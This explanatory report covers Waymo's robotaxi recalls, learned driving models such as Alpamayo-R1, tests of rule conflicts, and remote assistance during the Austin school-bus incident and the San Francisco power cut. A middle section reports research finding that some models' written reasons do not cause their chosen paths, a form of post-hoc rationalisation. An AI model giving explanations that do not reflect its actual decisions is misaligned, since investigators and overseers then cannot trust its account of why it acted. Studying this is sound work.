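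A traffic break is difficult for software because the officers give the instruction through the way they drive. There is no hand signal or closure sign, and the road beyond the patrol cars is empty. Hogan writes that he was confused when he first encountered a traffic break after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He responded safely without needing to know the manoeuvre's name or purpose.

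NHTSA had already warned in July about automated vehicles interfering with first responders. The danger at a traffic break is that people may be walking on the freeway ahead, believing the police have stopped all traffic.

On the day of the traffic break, Waymo changed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, three days after the change. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. Also on 11 November, California banned driverless freeway operation and Waymo paused it in every market. Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

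The closed-lane recall covers the same 4,488 vehicles as the recall over manual signals. Keeping the cars off freeways is a temporary measure, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

### Repairing one situation at a time

Waymo's recalls have largely addressed particular situations. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions earlier recalls over poles and similar fixed objects, stopped school buses, flooded roads, and a towed vehicle whose movement the software might predict wrongly. The June and November recalls added construction zones, closed lanes and officers who are temporarily out of view.

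The incident counts provide little evidence that the June repair worked. Waymo reported 13 cars entering freeway construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the number of recalled vehicles had grown by 16%, the company had added freeway service in Austin, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The rate per closure may therefore have fallen, if the cars passed more closures in the autumn. No one outside the company can know unless Waymo publishes how many closures its cars passed correctly.

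The incidents also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car misinterprets a closure, the next may too. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake is usually theirs alone. However, a company can warn the rest of its fleet as soon as the first car goes wrong, if it notices in time.

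A narrow software fix can fail to cover a closely related situation. Waymo said the June update improves a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 happened on an ordinary stretch of freeway where police were clearing debris. If the software works as Waymo described, a car there might not have used the improved response.

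Several of the faults are also alike in that the car began to respond correctly but did not follow through. Some cars at school buses, and the car at the intersection on 8 May, stopped and then drove on too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing on flooded roads, Waymo reported that on faster roads a car might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. A broader repair would keep the car stopped until it had evidence that the reason for stopping had ended. This might have prevented failures in situations that nobody had listed, but it would also leave more cars stuck behind broken-down buses or waiting after an officer had walked away without signalling.

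Waymo presents the recalls as evidence that its process works. A spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company moves into more complex environments. Waymo also points out that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

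There is a reasonable case for this approach, because a repair that works reaches every car in the fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn about traffic breaks separately. Hogan expects robotaxis to improve this way, one recall at a time. The safety record is weaker support. None of the 24 freeway incidents in the spring and autumn led to a collision, but even if they were independent, that record would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per incident, at the 95% confidence level. They were not fully independent, so the true limit is probably higher. Overall crash rates don't settle the question either, because so little driving involves closed lanes that a serious risk to road crews would barely change the average.

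CBS News reports that California's regulator will consider letting Waymo's cars back on freeways only after the company repairs the latest fault and provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations".

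## Learned models that reason about a scene

Waymo's recalls fixed its cars' behavior one situation at a time, and engineers may not have anticipated the next unusual situation. Some developers hope to handle such cases with a vision-language-action model, a learned model that produces driving actions from camera images and text, often with a written rationale. Ideally, a robotaxi behind a delivery van would predict that the van will stay there for a while, generate an explanation of why it is safe to pass, and then pass it.

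### From images to a reason and a path

The chip company Nvidia described one such model in detail in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the paper's experiments, the model received images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's motion over about the last two seconds. In some tests, it also received the planned route.

The model first turns the images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model combines these with tokens for the car's motion and any text, such as a navigation instruction, and generates a short reason one token at a time. On the blocked street, it might generate the sentence "The car will move left over the line because a van is blocking its lane."

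A smaller network, called the action expert, then produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into positions.

The action expert has access to the images, the car's motion and the written reason. The reason comes before the path, so it can influence the path, but this design does not ensure that it does.

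### Where the reasons come from

Training starts with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. The model then learns to predict paths from recorded driving. Nvidia's recordings cover 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities.

Even that much driving may not include any funeral processions or police traffic breaks. But people have described both in writing, so a model also trained on large amounts of text may be able to interpret a scene missing from its driving data. It still has to connect the written description to what the cameras show and to how it should steer.

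The model then learns to give reasons from 700,000 video segments, each with a written explanation of what the driver did. Driving recordings contain no explanations, so people or software must add them afterwards. For each segment, the labeller looks at the two seconds before a decision and lists what might have caused it. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's manoeuvre from a fixed list. This order keeps labellers from citing causes that the driver could not yet have seen. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced most of the labels, and people verified about a tenth.

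The list has 15 manoeuvres. One is a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to get round a blockage, which the robotaxi behind the van may need to do. Another covers stopping for school buses. None is specifically about obeying a police officer or flagger, although labellers may name any cause. Human labellers also discard illegal or unsafe driving, which keeps bad examples out of the data but may also remove justified violations that the model could have learned from.

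The labels are guesses about why somebody drove a certain way. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which describes a similar method, notes that the same movement can have different causes. A driver who slowed beside a van may have noticed a pedestrian's feet under it, or may have been looking for a parking space. XCoT-VLA's software generates several possible reasons and keeps the one that best fits the scene.

In the last stage of training, Alpamayo-R1 generates its own reasons and paths, and reinforcement learning rewards the better ones. Another model scores each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program checks whether the reason matches the path, for example whether a car described as slowing down does slow down. A third score penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage improved the quality of the reasons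 by 45% and their consistency with the path by 37%.

Giving reasons also made the paths more accurate. On a set of difficult recorded scenes, a version trained only on paths missed the human driver's path by an average of 0.99 metres over six seconds. A version that also named its manoeuvre missed by 0.93 metres, and one that gave full reasons missed by 0.87. About half of the gain came from naming the manoeuvre without explaining it. Each version made six predictions per scene and only the best one counted, so all three errors look smaller than they would for a car, which can follow only one path.

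When the model controlled a car in simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than it did with a path-only version. The test used 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, which Nvidia selected for their dense interactions. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they did not respond to what the car did. Nvidia also reports successful drives on city streets, with a delay of 99 milliseconds between receiving the images and producing a path.

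### A fast planner and a slower reasoner

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a car travels 1.3 metres in 99 milliseconds, so that delay is short enough for ordinary driving. But Alpamayo-R1's reasons are only a few sentences long. During a longer analysis that took two seconds, the car would travel 27 metres. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, says that lengthy written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

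One solution is to pair a fast planner, which produces a new path every cycle, with a slower model that interprets the scene and sends its result to the planner when ready. Waymo's onboard system uses this design. The company has also published a research model, EMMA (2024), which extends a language model to both scene understanding and path prediction.

Suppose the slower model takes two seconds to infer why a man is standing in the road, and the car then has to stop. If the fast planner keeps the car at a constant speed during the wait, the car will cover 27 metres before braking and another 15 while braking hard at 6 m/s², or 42 metres in all. If the planner brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the wait and then brakes hard, the total falls to 30 metres.

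The fast planner also has to keep avoiding collisions, because the man may start walking before the answer arrives. It should avoid moves that are hard to reverse, such as pulling into the oncoming lane. The answer will describe the scene as it was two seconds earlier, so the planner has to check that the answer still applies.

Some models write out their reasoning only when a scene seems to need it. AdaThinkDrive, which *Alpamayo-R1* cites as an example, learned when to do this through reinforcement learning. This saves time on easy roads, but the model has to recognise a difficult scene before reasoning about it, which is the problem anomaly detectors are designed to solve.

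Another option is to use language only during training. *XCoT-VLA* uses language models offline to supply the causes behind recorded driving, so the car does not have to wait for a language model on the road. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model may still drive better because it was trained on reasons, yet not reason in a way that explains its actions.

### Fetching the relevant law

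A language model's training text may include outdated traffic codes or rules from another state, so some researchers have the system look up the law. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues in which a retrieval module finds the provisions that apply to a scene. A language model then interprets them and advises the planner. If the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system retrieves the law on school buses, and the language model infers that the car should stop. The model also distinguishes binding laws from advisory guidelines and explains its advice.

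A system by Han and colleagues, described in the same survey, applies the law more strictly. It retrieves the rules for the scene and removes every manoeuvre that would break one. In a no-passing zone, for instance, the planner cannot change lanes to overtake.

Retrieval lets a developer update the traffic laws a model uses without retraining it, and an investigator can see which provision the system used. But Han's planner would stay behind the delivery van unless its database included an exception and its software detected that the exception applied. Cai's language model could identify an exception that nobody had encoded, but it could also invent one. Retrieval might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus failures, because some of those cars stopped for the bus, as the law requires, and then drove on too soon.

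### Questions about conflicting rules

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested how well 14 models could apply several traffic rules at once. They took the rules from official manuals and traffic codes in five countries and built matching scenes in the CARLA simulator. For each question, a model received four images of a scene and chose one of four answers. In a second version, a written description replaced the images. GPT-5 pro scored highest at every level of the image version.

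| Level | Rules in the question | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 2 | Several rules about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 3 | Several rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 4 | A mixture of both | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2% | 47.4% |

At level 5, one rule requires an action and another forbids it. This would happen if a driver had to make way for an ambulance but could do so only by crossing a solid line. Random guessing would score 25%, and the weakest models scored barely higher. GPT-5 pro scored 44%, which is about what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest.

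Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right. That suggests the conflicts had fairly clear answers, unlike the choice between waiting behind the van and crossing the line. Perception explains little of the gap, because replacing the images with text raised GPT-5 pro's score at level 5 by only three points.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 35% at level 5. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 37%, and adding retrieved information raised it to 41%. When the researchers also trained it on questions from the benchmark, it reached 60%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style of the questions, because the training and test questions came from the same process.

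All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The answer key is also open to dispute, because the paper cites Chinese traffic law for the principle that decides which rule takes priority, although the paper's rules come from five countries.

### Street scenes in Lima and New York

In Robusto-2, the comparison of drivers and models by Cespedes and colleagues, each person and model answered 20 questions about each of 20 five-second clips of real dashcam footage. Many of the questions had no single correct answer. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it provides no human accuracy score to compare the models with. Drivers from Lima and New York gave similar answers, and the city a clip came from made little difference.

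One Lima clip shows a man with a guitar and several street vendors among the cars. Drivers mentioned both. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a later model in the family that Nvidia used for Alpamayo-R1, described only two pedestrians, one crossing the road and one standing near a vehicle. It also rated the scene as fairly common, which the researchers say is because it identified the vendors as ordinary pedestrians.

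In a car, this mistake could lead to a wrong forecast of the person's movements, because someone who is crossing will soon leave the road, while a vendor may stay between the lanes and walk up to any car that stops.

A Gemini model's answer about a New York clip was that cross traffic had the right of way because of a red light, but there was no light. The question included the phrase "this intersection", which may have contributed to the mistake.

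People disagreed on some questions too. In another Lima clip, one driver thought pedestrians could cross safely because the cars were moving fairly slowly, while another thought they could not because there was oncoming traffic and no designated crossing.

### A test for justified violations

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models break rules only for good reasons. They simulated pedestrians in a small town of square tiles, with a language model making each pedestrian's decisions, so the results apply to cars only by analogy.

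Before each decision, the model gives the situation five scores from 1 to 100, including the perceived risk of breaking the rule and the benefit of doing so. The most important score is legitimacy, which depends on three questions:

- Would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Is the violation as small as possible?
- Is there no lawful way to achieve the same result?

If the legitimacy score is below the pedestrian's threshold, the pedestrian has to obey the rule, no matter how useful breaking it would be. The model sets each threshold from a description of the pedestrian's character, so cautious pedestrians get higher thresholds.

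In one scenario, a café catches fire and the way out crosses a road with a red light. Pedestrians using GPT-4o broke the rules in their way in 81% of their decisions, compared with 12% for a standard simulated agent. They went back to obeying the rules soon after leaving the fire. The researchers also tested the system without the legitimacy threshold:

| Behaviour, using GPT-4o | Full system | No threshold | Standard agent |
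|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied a jaywalker when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The standard agent was a weak comparison because its software rated events by their significance in someone's social life. A fire therefore scored only 29 out of 100 on average, and some agents queued at the red light. Comparing the system with and without the threshold is more informative, because nothing else changed.

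The threshold is also not strictly enforced, because it is an instruction in a prompt, and the same language model both produces the legitimacy score and applies the threshold. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, pedestrians obeyed the officer only 71% of the time. A programmer could enforce the threshold in ordinary code, but the score would still come from the model. Thirty people rated samples of the system's reasoning 5.8 out of 7 on average, against 3.4 for the standard agent. The raters did not make the decisions themselves, so the study has no human baseline for when to break a rule.

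If the robotaxi applied these questions, it would probably stay behind the delivery van. In the simulation, being 15 minutes late for a meeting did not justify jaywalking, so a two-minute delay would hardly justify crossing a solid line. If the van had broken down and the robotaxi could neither wait nor turn round, crossing might be justified.

### Whether the stated reason causes the action

In PAVE, the written scores affect the decision, but for a vision-language-action model, researchers have to test whether the written reason affects the vehicle's path at all.

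*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers gave models reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, all in the same scene. The three resulting paths were nearly identical whenever the model also had the images or the car's recent motion, whereas they would have been very different if the reason controlled the path. The reason had no measurable effect under any condition in Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model. It had a small effect in another model, OpenREAD, but only when the researchers removed the images.

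The result means that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason is poor evidence of why it chose a path. Ignoring a false reason is not a fault in itself, because a car that accelerated hard in response to one would be dangerous. Training may explain the result. Labellers write each reason to fit the scene and the driver's path, so the reason seldom adds anything the model could not get from the images and the car's motion.

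Alpamayo-R1's 37% gain in consistency is compatible with this result. If the images show a red light, a model can generate both an explanation that it is stopping for the light and a path that stops, without either affecting the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* calls this risk post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a coherent explanation that did not lead to the decision.

The reasons also seem to be useful, because the versions of Alpamayo-R1 that learned from them drove better in difficult scenes. Learning to explain a manoeuvre may train the network to pick out the relevant parts of a scene, even if the explanation does not affect the path the car takes. Passengers benefit from the better driving either way, but a crash investigator cannot rely on an explanation such as "crossed the line to pass a stalled van", because the car may have crossed for some other reason.

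### Altered scenes and repeated questions

Another way to test a reason is to change the scene and see whether the path changes with it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object that the reason relies on and has the model generate a new reason and path. A car that is slowing down only for a pedestrian should stop slowing down when the pedestrian is removed from the image.

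Earlier findings suggest that some planners would do badly on this kind of test. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites research in which planners' paths hardly changed when the images were severely corrupted but changed a lot when the researchers altered the car's reported speed. Such planners mostly continue the car's current motion, which is usually right in ordinary traffic but not when something unexpected requires the car to stop.

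Describing DriveCombo's scenes in words changed GPT-5 pro's scores by only two to six points, but the model's accuracy fell by over 20 points when the number of rules in a scene rose from two to four or five.

A model's answer can also change when the question and the scene stay the same. Cespedes and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times. On questions with a 1-to-10 scale, such as how hazardous a scene was, a model's ratings of the same clip had a standard deviation of 1.13 points. The standard deviation between clips was 0.85, so the ratings varied more between repetitions than between clips. The researchers had set the models to generate answers with some randomness. A developer could turn this off to make the answers repeatable, but they would not necessarily be correct.

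### From answering questions to driving

Ma and colleagues also tested whether training on traffic rules improves driving. They trained two models on DriveCombo and had them predict a car's path in nuScenes, a collection of real drives. They report that one model, a version of LLaVA-1.6, reduced its average distance from the human driver's path by 17%, from 3.24 metres to 2.68. But the three distances behind the 2.68 figure average 2.83 metres, which makes the reduction about 13%.

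Training the same model on DriveQA, an older set of questions about single rules, had already reduced the distance to 2.91 metres. Learning traffic rules therefore seems to help with predicting paths, but learning combinations of rules added little. Distance from a human's path is also a poor measure of lawfulness, because a path half a metre from the human's can be on the wrong side of a solid line.

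In tests on recorded drives, the model's predictions never affect what happens next. On the road, a small error slightly changes the car's position, which may lead to a larger error. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that good results on recordings do not necessarily carry over to a model that controls the car. Nvidia's simulation results are stronger evidence because the model controls the simulated car, but they count how often the car leaves the road or has a close encounter, not broken traffic rules.

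### Compared with written rules

Reasoning models cover more situations than written rules because a vision-language-action model produces a path even for a scene nobody foresaw. However, it also produces one when it misinterprets a scene, for example by treating the vendors who fill a road as pedestrians.

Written rules are more predictable than learned models. If a rulebook ranks clearance above delay, that ranking applies in every scene, and an engineer who reverses it can calculate how the choice between two given paths will change. Retraining a network to recognise street vendors could also change how the car behaves at crosswalks, and engineers would have to run tests to find out whether it did.

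Rules are also easier to check than a model's rationale, because a program can test whether a path follows them. A person can read the rationale, but the path may not depend on it.

A developer could combine a learned model with written rules by having the model supply the facts behind vague terms such as "stalled". The model would report that the van's hazard lights are on and that its driver is carrying a parcel to a door, and the rules would determine whether those facts justify crossing the line. Engineers can check such reports against labelled scenes, which is easier than judging whether a whole decision was right. But the rules would depend on the model's report being correct, so the planner would need a separate check for oncoming vehicles before the car crossed the line.

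## Stopping, waiting or asking a remote human

A robotaxi that combines a learned model with written rules may still be unable to determine whether a van ahead is stalled. It can then slow down, stop in its lane, pull over, or ask a remote human.

Slowing down makes sense when watching a little longer will probably settle the question. A car 30 metres behind the van reaches it in 2.7 seconds at 25 mph, but in 6.7 seconds at 10 mph. A car should stop in its lane when its software cannot find an acceptable path, or when a fault makes it unsafe to continue. It should pull over when it can still drive safely but should not continue the trip, for example because it has lost its data connection. Asking a remote human helps when a person could answer a question at a glance that the car cannot settle by watching longer.

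### Choosing where to stop

A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue. A car can meet this definition whether it is parked at the kerb or stopped in its lane. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

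"Minimal" risk only means lower risk than the alternatives, and in some places stopping is the worst option. A freight train at 55 mph can take a mile to stop, so a train driver who sees a car halted on a level crossing can do little to avoid hitting it. The software has to resolve any uncertainty before the crossing and enter only if there is room on the far side. Once the car is on the tracks, it should usually keep going, even if the software cannot interpret something further down the road.

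A stopped car can also harm people who are nowhere near it. In December 2025 an ambulance in San Francisco arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its route, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions another Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

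Pulling over clears the road, but moving the car after a collision can cause further harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, after which getting out of traffic would usually be sensible, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

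She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The Cruise car's response suited the collision its software had inferred. A car that has hit something and cannot locate the object should stay still, because blocking a lane does much less harm than driving over someone. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. The letter does not describe any check for a person under the car. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

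### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, a distant human answers queries from the vehicle or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link.

According to Waymo's letter, a car that encounters an ambiguous scene sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. A system then assigns the request to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Assistants do not watch particular cars, so an assistant may know nothing about the scene until the request arrives.

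Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its assistants get the vehicle's view of the scene, its audio and its planned actions. In the van example, an assistant might see the parked van and the robotaxi's proposed route around it. The request could be a simple question, such as whether the van is parked, or an invitation to suggest a path.

Waymo says a remote assistant's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including thinking time. The car keeps observing the road in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it works out what to do before the answer arrives, for example if the van drives away.

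If an answer arrives, the car's software decides whether to use it. Suppose the assistant suggests a path across the solid line and a cyclist then approaches from the other direction. The robotaxi can reject the path or wait until the cyclist has passed. May Mobility, another operator, says its vehicles can also adjust a suggestion. Afterwards, the assistant returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

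The car can reject a bad path suggested by a remote human because its sensors can separately detect whether the path is clear. Rejecting the human's wrong answer to a factual question is much harder, because the car asked the question when its own evidence was inconclusive.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a wrong answer from a remote human. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video evidence.

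At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no central divider. The bus flashed its red lights and extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

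The board has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report on seven companies, raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Both explanations seem unlikely, because the assistant worked in Michigan, Waymo's median delay to its US centres is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

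Markey's office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is right, at least when the advice is a factual answer. The car had stopped, as the law required, and would probably have continued to obey the law if it had never contacted a remote human. The incident happened about two months after Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix.

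The car could have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it had estimated a 90% probability that the signals were active, and that assistants answer this question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active would still be about 8%, which is too high to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce it to about 0.1% if the two people's errors were independent. They might not be, since both would see the same images.

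A car that treated every "No" as unreliable would sometimes get stuck facing a parked bus with its lights off. But that error would cause a delay of only a few minutes, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for driving on than for staying put.

The assistant's working conditions may also matter. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, and each assistant sees a scene for a few seconds, while a driver on the street would have watched it develop. But five drivers who were on the street also passed the bus. A person is a useful safeguard only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake as the car. A company can find out how likely that is only by testing assistants on the questions its cars send them.

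### When many cars ask at once

A remote assistant can answer only one request at a time, so the number of assistants a company needs depends on how often its cars ask and how long each answer takes:

assistants busy on average = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per answer

If 1,000 cars each request help once every ten minutes and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and keeps 50 assistants busy on average. If requests arrive at random, more than 60 assistants will be needed at once about 7% of the time, so the company needs some spare staff even on a normal day.

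If each car requests help once a minute, the same fleet needs 500 assistants. With only 70, it would get 140 answers a minute, or one per car about every seven minutes. A car that drove for one minute between requests would then wait about six minutes for each answer, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle one request from each car every 21 minutes. That may be ample on an ordinary day, since cars in different cities usually have unrelated problems. But if one event confuses hundreds of cars at once, some will have to wait for an answer.

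### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Some cars also asked a remote human to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment.

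According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, its cars met the first dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

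Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but they add up to at least 53 hours. KQED and the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, including the heavy traffic, and that the figure does not measure its effect on congestion.

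According to the city's account, firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was in the way before other units could get in. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Its crew called at 5:28 for help moving a Waymo, but the car was not moved promptly, and staff called again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would arrive.

Another Waymo fully blocked a street and held up a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes. One city transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo.

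SFMTA counted 42 separate reports about automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service but still had to get its cars off the street. The city admits that it cannot tell from its records which effects came from the robotaxis and which from the power cut, and its staff had more urgent work than reporting stalled cars.

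The assistants' average workload does not seem to explain the backlog. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If the crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m., there would have been about 19 a minute, and even if each had needed a 30-second answer, only about ten assistants would have been busy. The requests must have been heavily concentrated or taken much longer to answer. If all 829 cars had been in the area at once and each had made a request every six minutes, 30-second answers would have occupied about 70 assistants and left none for the rest of the fleet.

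Stalled cars may also have caused further requests by creating traffic that other cars had trouble interpreting. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam could require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if assistants handle each request separately.

The cars could have had a limit on how long they waited for an answer. Waymo told Markey that its vehicles can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In San Francisco, however, the reported problem was slow answers, not lost contact, and some cars waited where they were. Aurora says its trucks pull over or do something equally safe if an assistant fails to respond "for whatever reason", which would include a long queue of requests. In heavy traffic, though, a car may not be able to reach the kerb.

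### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

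Eliminating requests is more practical than hiring enough assistants for the worst day, because a tenfold surge would need ten times as many. But it also removes a human check, so Waymo may have accepted more risk in exchange for less congestion. How much more depends on how often assistants stopped cars from entering dangerous intersections, and Waymo does not publish how often they answered "No".

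The repair also addresses only power cuts. San Francisco's agencies are more worried about a major earthquake, which could damage roads, start fires and cut communications at the same time. A car with information about a blackout would still have to interpret rubble and improvised detours, and it could not contact a remote human if the mobile network failed.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers. Fire and emergency officials wanted their "avoid the area" notices sent directly to the cars' software, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing. The state regulator's staff later asked for more information on protecting riders during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). KQED reports that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry about another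 traffic breakdown involving the company on 4 July.

### Disclosures and rules

Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and none of them would disclose it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, although it said that requests per mile had fallen. Without it, nobody outside a company can use the staffing formula to judge whether it has enough assistants. The companies disclosed more about where their assistants work and what they can do:

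| Company | Where assistants work | Typical delay, one way | Power to move a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 0.10–0.14 s | None |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Direct control at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 0.15 s (US), 0.25 s (abroad) | Can prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
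| Zoox | United States | 0.33 s at worst | None |

Tesla says its staff take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph. They could then free a stuck car without waiting for a tow truck. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February that it had never used its tool for moving a car remotely at 2 mph outside training.

Markey's office considers the differences in delay a serious safety risk and cites research suggesting that 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 25 mph travels more than 3 metres in that time. This matters a great deal to someone steering, but much less to someone answering a question for a stationary car. The waits of two minutes or more in San Francisco were at least 480 times as long as Waymo's overseas delay, and a faster link would hardly have shortened them.

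The office also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive and keeps the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. The concern is reasonable because American traffic rules differ from Philippine ones, although the assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan.

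There are no federal standards for remote assistance. An industry group has published a voluntary code of best practice, and Waymo says an outside auditor confirmed in 2025 that it follows the code. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and has announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications and for connection delays, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

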